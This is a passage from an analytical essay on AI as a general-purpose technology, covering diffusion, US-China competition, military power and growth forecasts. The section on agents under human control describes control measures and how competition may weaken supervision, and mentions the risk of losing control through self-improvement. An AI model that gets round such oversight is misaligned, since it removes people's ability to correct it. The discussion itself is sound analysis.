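Three revolutions are few cases from which to derive a law. Ding told ECIPE that he went through this history looking for lessons about AI and found that the evidence pointed to diffusion, so the same history cannot serve as an independent test of his theory. He also compares many countries statistically, but this comparison covers only one part of the argument, the link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers.

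Ding's choice of technologies is also open to dispute. His first two cases rest on iron machinery and machine tools instead of the usual steam and electricity. He has a good reason in the second case, since electricity did little for American productivity until the 1920s, when the United States was already ahead. But a scholar who knows which country won and can choose from dozens of technologies will usually find one that the winner used widely.

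Daniel Drezner makes a related complaint, arguing that the theory is of little use to governments if nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answers that researchers have begun to do so, for example by counting how many technical fields have patents that use a technology's vocabulary. This method avoids a problem with patent citations, which made electricity look narrow, but it still measures invention rather than use. Drezner also finds the theory "devoid of politics", because if decades pass between adoption and power, few leaders will invest in benefits that arrive under their successors. Ding concedes part of this, since the gains from diffusion go to scattered users who rarely lobby together, whereas firms in a favoured industry know what they stand to gain.

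### The United States and China

Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. He counted 159 American universities that meet a low quality threshold for training AI engineers, against 29 in China. American companies and universities also write more AI research papers together than their Chinese counterparts, which he takes as a sign that the people who apply the technology talk to those who invent it. Both measures are indirect. The university count, for example, doesn't show how many engineers each university trains or whether ordinary firms hire them.

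Ding therefore treats education as the main industrial policy for AI. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommends that governments support community colleges and certificate programmes. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about keeping advanced inventions from China, and that turning away Chinese students would damage America's supply of engineers.

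Ding told ECIPE that he did not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030. He counts from 2012, when the program AlexNet showed how well deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) could recognise images. He described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades in an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026).

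Other analysts think China has understood this better than the United States. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argues that China concentrates on spreading AI while America pursues breakthroughs. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the United States leads in software and agents, while China leads in physical AI, such as robots. If Chinese factories adopt AI faster than American offices do, Ding's forecast could be wrong even if his theory is right.

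The theory faces a more serious challenge if AI does not follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and may drive its own spread. If agents can do much of the ordinary engineering needed to adapt AI to each industry, the number of human engineers will matter less. If AI-driven research makes an early lead decisive, diffusion will matter less too.

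### Electricity and armies

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) extends this reasoning from economic leadership to military power, using electricity as its example. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, worked at the AI company DeepMind.

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical systems for aiming and firing guns, rather than the decisive weapon people expected in the late nineteenth century. Magazines of the time described rays that would blow up an enemy's ammunition from afar. Electricity also helped armed forces indirectly by making factories more productive. In the Second World War, American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

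The military gains came slowly. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for skills and equipment. Shortly before World War I, civilian electricians in the United States earned about $100 a month, two and a half times what the army paid a sergeant with similar skills. The army preferred direct current for its coastal forts but eventually had to accept alternating current because commercial suppliers had chosen it.

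This dependence is the basis of Ding and Dafoe's main claim, that a general-purpose technology favours militaries with a strong civilian industry behind them. They compare Britain with Russia, which did not match Britain's 1910 output of electricity per person until 1930. The Russian military worked hard at electrification and had successes, including advanced electric mines and the jamming of Japanese radio in 1904, but it could not equip a whole army. At Tannenberg in 1914, where German forces captured 100,000 men, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Its operators could not encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned the army's marching orders.

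Russia's general backwardness might explain this just as well, so Ding and Dafoe also examined the submarine, a military technology of the same period that was not general-purpose. Russia stayed much closer to Britain in submarines. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels and Russia's Bars class sank eight. The comparison is clever but imperfect, since these submarines were diesel-electric and so depended on electrical equipment. It does show that a country could build a small fleet of advanced machines without an electrified economy.

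Ding and Dafoe infer that AI will affect military power most through communications, intelligence, logistics, decision support and more productive factories, and less through autonomous weapons. The advantage from a general-purpose technology builds up from many improvements, so a rival can't catch up by acquiring a single weapon, as it could with the atomic bomb, and governments have no such moment to watch for. The political scientist Michael Horowitz agrees. He compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), and told ChinaTalk, in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, that people looking for an AI equivalent of the nuclear weapon are missing the point.

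Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about which militaries AI will benefit most. Horowitz suggests that because private companies drive AI, it could spread quickly to the world's militaries and narrow the gaps between them, although he notes that the cost of computing might prevent this. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is much easier than reorganising an army around it. If the strongest militaries also have the strongest AI industries, AI could reinforce their lead.

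They also suggest that the slow build-up could last until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. They extrapolate that date from electricity alone, and they warn that AI, unlike electricity, can act autonomously. Dafoe (2022) had taken a different view a year earlier in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter, where he expected AI to transform politics and the economy faster than most earlier general-purpose technologies had.

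### Two views of AI risk

Dafoe's earlier essay, also titled *AI Governance* (2020), discusses what the general-purpose view means for people trying to reduce the risks of AI. Many of them start from what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which concerns an AI agent far more capable than any human. The main danger on this view is that people lose control of such an agent, perhaps permanently. A race between developers makes this danger worse, because each has a reason to cut corners on safety.

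The general-purpose perspective draws attention to dangers that don't require superintelligence. Better sensors and image analysis could reveal where a country hides its nuclear missiles, which would make a first strike more tempting. AI could also make repression easier and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Dafoe calls such dangers structural risks because they arise from the situation people are in rather than from malice or carelessness. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, tank warfare and climate change, and engineers could not have prevented these by being more careful.

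The choice of perspective affects where effort should go. Someone who expects superintelligence to emerge suddenly and soon should concentrate on the few laboratories likely to build it. Someone who expects structural harm needs to involve diplomats, economists and regulators too. (Dafoe describes a third perspective, in which many AI systems interact like species in an ecology, and its practical lessons are similar.)

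Dafoe keeps both views partly because he is very uncertain which dangers will matter most. The views are also compatible. Even if superintelligence is the greatest danger, more ordinary AI would already have changed the world by the time it arrived, and a world of hostile governments and weakened democracies would handle it badly. He compares this with cancer, where discouraging smoking can achieve more than paying for chemotherapy. The argument for breadth is sound, but it is little help in dividing a limited budget, and Dafoe accepts that it makes setting priorities harder.

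### Workers who lose

In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe adds that people who expect to lose from a general-purpose technology may resist it, with results ranging from minor regulations to revolutions. Manuel Trajtenberg, who helped originate the concept, had examined this problem in *AI as the Next GPT*, a 2018 paper on the political economy of AI. He argued that people who lose their jobs or status may turn against AI even if it makes society richer overall. Voters in a modern democracy can act on such anger in ways that most hand-loom weavers in early industrial Britain could not. A backlash could also slow AI's diffusion, which in Ding's theory would reduce a country's power.

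Trajtenberg distinguished innovations that enhance workers from those that replace them. An AI system that helps a nurse spot a dangerous infection makes the nurse's work more valuable, while one that answers every call to a help desk replaces the staff.

Trajtenberg wanted schools to put more weight on creative thinking and social skills, and less on the routine work for which industrial-era schools prepared children. Ding wants engineers who can spread the technology, while Trajtenberg wants everyone else to be able to live with it. Trajtenberg also proposed turning personal services, such as child care and care of the elderly, into professions with better training. Demand for these services is likely to grow as populations age, and people often want a human to provide them. However, governments or families would have to pay for much of the training.

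The third proposal, to steer innovation towards tools that enhance workers, is the hardest to carry out because the same invention often enhances some workers and replaces others. Dafoe gives the example of calculating machines, which replaced people who did sums for a living and made other mathematical skills more valuable. The effects of a general-purpose technology also depend heavily on co-invention by the firms that use it. A hospital might use an AI model to support its staff, while an insurer uses the same model to cut jobs. A government that funds only AI developers would therefore have limited influence over how AI affects workers, and would need to reach employers as well.

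## Whether AI will break the historical pattern

Ding's advice to governments and the forecasts of slow productivity gains both assume that AI will spread much as electricity and computers did. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest defence of this assumption. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions, rather than the technology itself, will set the pace of change. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

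### Why better AI might not mean faster change

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will affect the economy slowly even if its capabilities advance fast. They argue that AI affects the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it, and that the main barriers to use lie outside the technology, in the habits of organisations, in law, and in the time needed for real-world testing. If both premises are true, better AI cannot remove the barriers quickly. Their prediction does not depend on slow progress in capabilities, and when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this was no reason to agree with them.

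They divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages, each with its own limit on speed. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion follows as organisations, laws and social norms change to make use of them. Narayanan applied a similar list to software in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In his version, models improve, companies build coding agents on them, programmers learn to work with the agents, and the industry reorganises, perhaps with firms writing their own software instead of buying it. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun.

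The main examples come from hospitals and roads. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars improved through repeated practice and correction, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars took over two decades because each round of practice had to be safe on real streets.

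These cases only partly support the second premise. The sepsis tool was a bad predictor, which is a fault in the technology. Narayanan also reports that users' most common worry about agents is reliability, and that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Low reliability helps explain slow adoption so far, but developers could fix it without hospitals or legislatures changing how they work.

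Narayanan and Kapoor have become more guarded about AI that improves itself. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that even self-improving AI would not overcome the external barriers. A footnote conceded, however, that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build their own better successors. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. He still doubted that such a break would transform the economy quickly, since a new medical treatment, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced an organisation to study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things. They still held that human and organisational change limits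 the pace more than capabilities do.

### A prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and use simple software. Fast calculation helps in chess, but they think most of the remaining error in forecasting is due to chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit.

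Scott Alexander disagreed in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. He argued that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are as accurate as a forecaster can be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was about people with training and tools, whose abilities are not fixed by biology.

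AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead had fallen from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26, a statistical tie.

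The prediction has not been refuted, since the bots have only matched human forecasters and neither comparison was confined to geopolitics. But a tie doesn't show whether people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If they are, the bots should stall at about this level; otherwise, they should soon pull ahead. Either way, the economic effect may come from price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance of one event at 7%. A human with a proven forecasting record put it at 5–10%. One question cannot establish accuracy, but many firms that would never hire a forecasting team could afford forecasts at that price.

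### Research as something AI can do

Electricity made it worthwhile for factory owners to redesign their plants, but they still had to work out the new designs themselves. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's terms, an ordinary general-purpose technology such as electricity raises the return to a better application, while a method of invention also lowers the cost of developing it.

The idea of inventing a method of invention comes from Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, which he saw as a way of inventing new varieties rather than as one invention. Breeders crossed inbred lines to get higher yields, but no single hybrid suited every climate, so they had to repeat the process for each region. But farmers in Alabama got suitable hybrids years after farmers in Iowa, partly because seed companies went first to the places where they expected to earn most.

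Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018). They sorted 95,840 scientific publications from 1955 to 2015 into robotics, systems that follow symbolic rules, and systems that learn from data. Work on learning systems grew rapidly after 2009, and much of the growth came from researchers applying them in other sciences. By 2015, nearly two-thirds of the publications on learning systems were outside computer science. Cockburn and colleagues concluded that deep learning might be a general-purpose method of invention.

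Their evidence shows that scientists took up the tool, but not that they discovered more with it. In later work, economists often assume that AI does increase discovery. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) estimates AI's possible contribution to productivity by assuming that AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, so the estimate cannot test that assumption.

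### When automated research speeds up growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what would have to be true in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Let *A* be the stock of ideas, *K* the stock of capital, including computers, and *S* the number of human researchers. In a simple version of their model, new ideas arrive at the rate

*K*^β *S*^λ *A*^φ.

The exponent β measures how much research depends on machines, and rises as they take over more of it. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the next one, and is negative if ideas get harder to find. New ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If output is *A*^σ *K*^α *L*^(1−α), where *L* is labour, this loop makes growth accelerate without limit when

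βσ > (1 − α)(1 − φ).

Suppose α is one-third and σ is 1. If past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones (φ = 0), β only has to exceed two-thirds, so research need not be fully automated. If φ is −1, β would have to exceed four-thirds. Doubling the machines would then have to more than double the flow of ideas, so even a fully automated laboratory would probably fall short as long as making goods still needs workers. Below the threshold, automating research can still raise growth, but only to a higher steady rate. Resolving the dispute therefore depends partly on knowing how fast ideas are getting harder to find, which AI developers cannot settle by building a better model.

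In this version, plentiful machines can make up for scarce researchers. Aghion and colleagues also considered tasks that cannot easily replace one another, where growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. A drug company that designs molecules a thousand times faster still has to wait for clinical trials. Computer scientists call this problem Amdahl's law. Kapoor and Narayanan cite it in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), writing that a hundredfold speed-up in the parts AI can do might speed up the whole only slightly. The overall gain depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. A hundredfold speed-up of half the work makes the whole about twice as fast, and the same speed-up of nine-tenths makes it about nine times as fast.

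### What AI has done in research so far

The best evidence on AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic gave access to internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work.

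AI agents have done worse at research with a less definite goal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and when automated reviews found faults, they mostly added caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

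Two papers are a small sample. The judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and they recruited collaborators who did not all share their views. The two findings are compatible because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. A laboratory might improve its models a great deal through such tasks alone, but nobody yet knows how much.

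Mathematics shows how much AI can do when a computer can check the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by LessWrong author djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

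Narayanan said in his July keynote that AI was far from making the great creative leaps of human science, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. That judgement already looks too cautious for mathematics. His broader distinction between work that a machine can verify and work that it cannot still fits the evidence fairly well. Mathematicians also need no patients, permits or factories, so their field is a poor guide to how soon discoveries will raise output elsewhere.

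### Agents and the work of adapting to AI

In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the technology is a passive input. An AI agent might do some of the co-invention that users have always done themselves, which could shorten the usual delay.

Software is an early test case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and a rewrite of that size would once have taken a team many months. At least one kind of technical adaptation has therefore become much faster.

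The Bun rewrite was a favourable case, however. The old program showed exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun's users did not have to change how they worked. Anthropic had also bought Bun in late 2025, so it was using its own technology on its own product. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is only about a third of the work in new software, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it. If so, instant coding would make a project 1.5 times as fast.

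Similar claims need a close look at what people contributed. Google said in May 2026 that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code.

Hospitals are a harder test for AI agents. Agents could connect an AI model to patient records, redesign the rota and write the training material, which would remove some of the cost that has slowed adoption. But they could not give themselves regulatory approval as medical devices or take responsibility when a patient dies. They also could not settle the dispute between doctors and administrators over who gets a stress test, because that dispute is about authority and money. According to the magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses over 250 AI models and has still hired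 55% more radiologists.

In a reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. He has a point about some of the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on a survey of about 50 uses of prediction software, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, where most institutions still use simple statistical methods. Slow uptake of complicated formulas is weak evidence about how quickly software that can install itself and answer questions will spread. Doctors have also taken up AI quickly. Most American doctors report using it, though Narayanan and Kapoor note that this includes transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

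Adaptation could also come from new firms, which have no old system to convert. A company that starts with agents doing most of its work does not need to persuade existing managers to give up authority. New firms can enter software or marketing fairly easily, but in medicine they still need licences and insurance. People can relax those requirements, and will come under pressure to do so if the agents are good.

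### Whether agents stay under human control

The expectation of gradual change depends on people continuing to decide where agents work and what they may do. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep this control without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. They would limit each system's access to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and have it stop automatically when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They think firms will want such supervision because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo overtook the more aggressive Cruise.

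The example is encouraging, but crashes are public and regulators could revoke Cruise's licence. A firm whose agents make mistakes that nobody notices for years faces much weaker pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. The same competition could weaken lighter forms of supervision as agents get faster and more numerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis.

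Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI, the main danger in Dafoe's superintelligence perspective. Slow adoption would offer limited protection even against ordinary misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can do harm without first reorganising a company. Their case for safety depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on public investment in defence, which they say has been underwhelming.

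### How fast the economy could grow

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Acemoglu forecasts a gain so small that people might not notice it, as Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue instead that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth about ten times as fast, because an AI workforce can expand much faster than a human one and a larger workforce also produces more ideas. They examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive.

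Korinek, Jones and co-authors published scenarios in September 2026 that cover much of this range. In the slowest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the fastest, the economy grows 15% a year, doubling every five years.

OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* summarises an article of the same name, also from September 2026, by the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas. They examine growth predictions such as the 10–15% a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested, and the 30% or more in an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Moll and Imas argue for a baseline of 4–5%.

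Rough arithmetic shows how much the speed of automation matters to these figures. Suppose that every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, that AI does its share at no cost, and that the workers it displaces move to the remaining tasks. If AI takes over 30% of all work, output rises by 43%. That adds about 3.6% a year if spread over ten years, but nearly 20% a year if spread over two. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a model in which growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, a result that surprised its makers. In the simpler calculation above, growth that fast would require the automation to happen within about two years, and it would end when the automation did.

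On the same assumptions, AI would have to take over about a fifth of all work to raise growth from 2% to 4.5% for a decade, and about 70% to raise it to 15%. Growth could reach 4.5% even if hospitals and courts changed slowly, provided offices and software firms moved fast. Growth of 15% would also require AI to take over a great deal of physical work and to be allowed in most of the regulated economy. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4.5% is therefore much easier to reconcile with what is known about adoption, although it would still be about twice the American economy's growth rate in recent decades.
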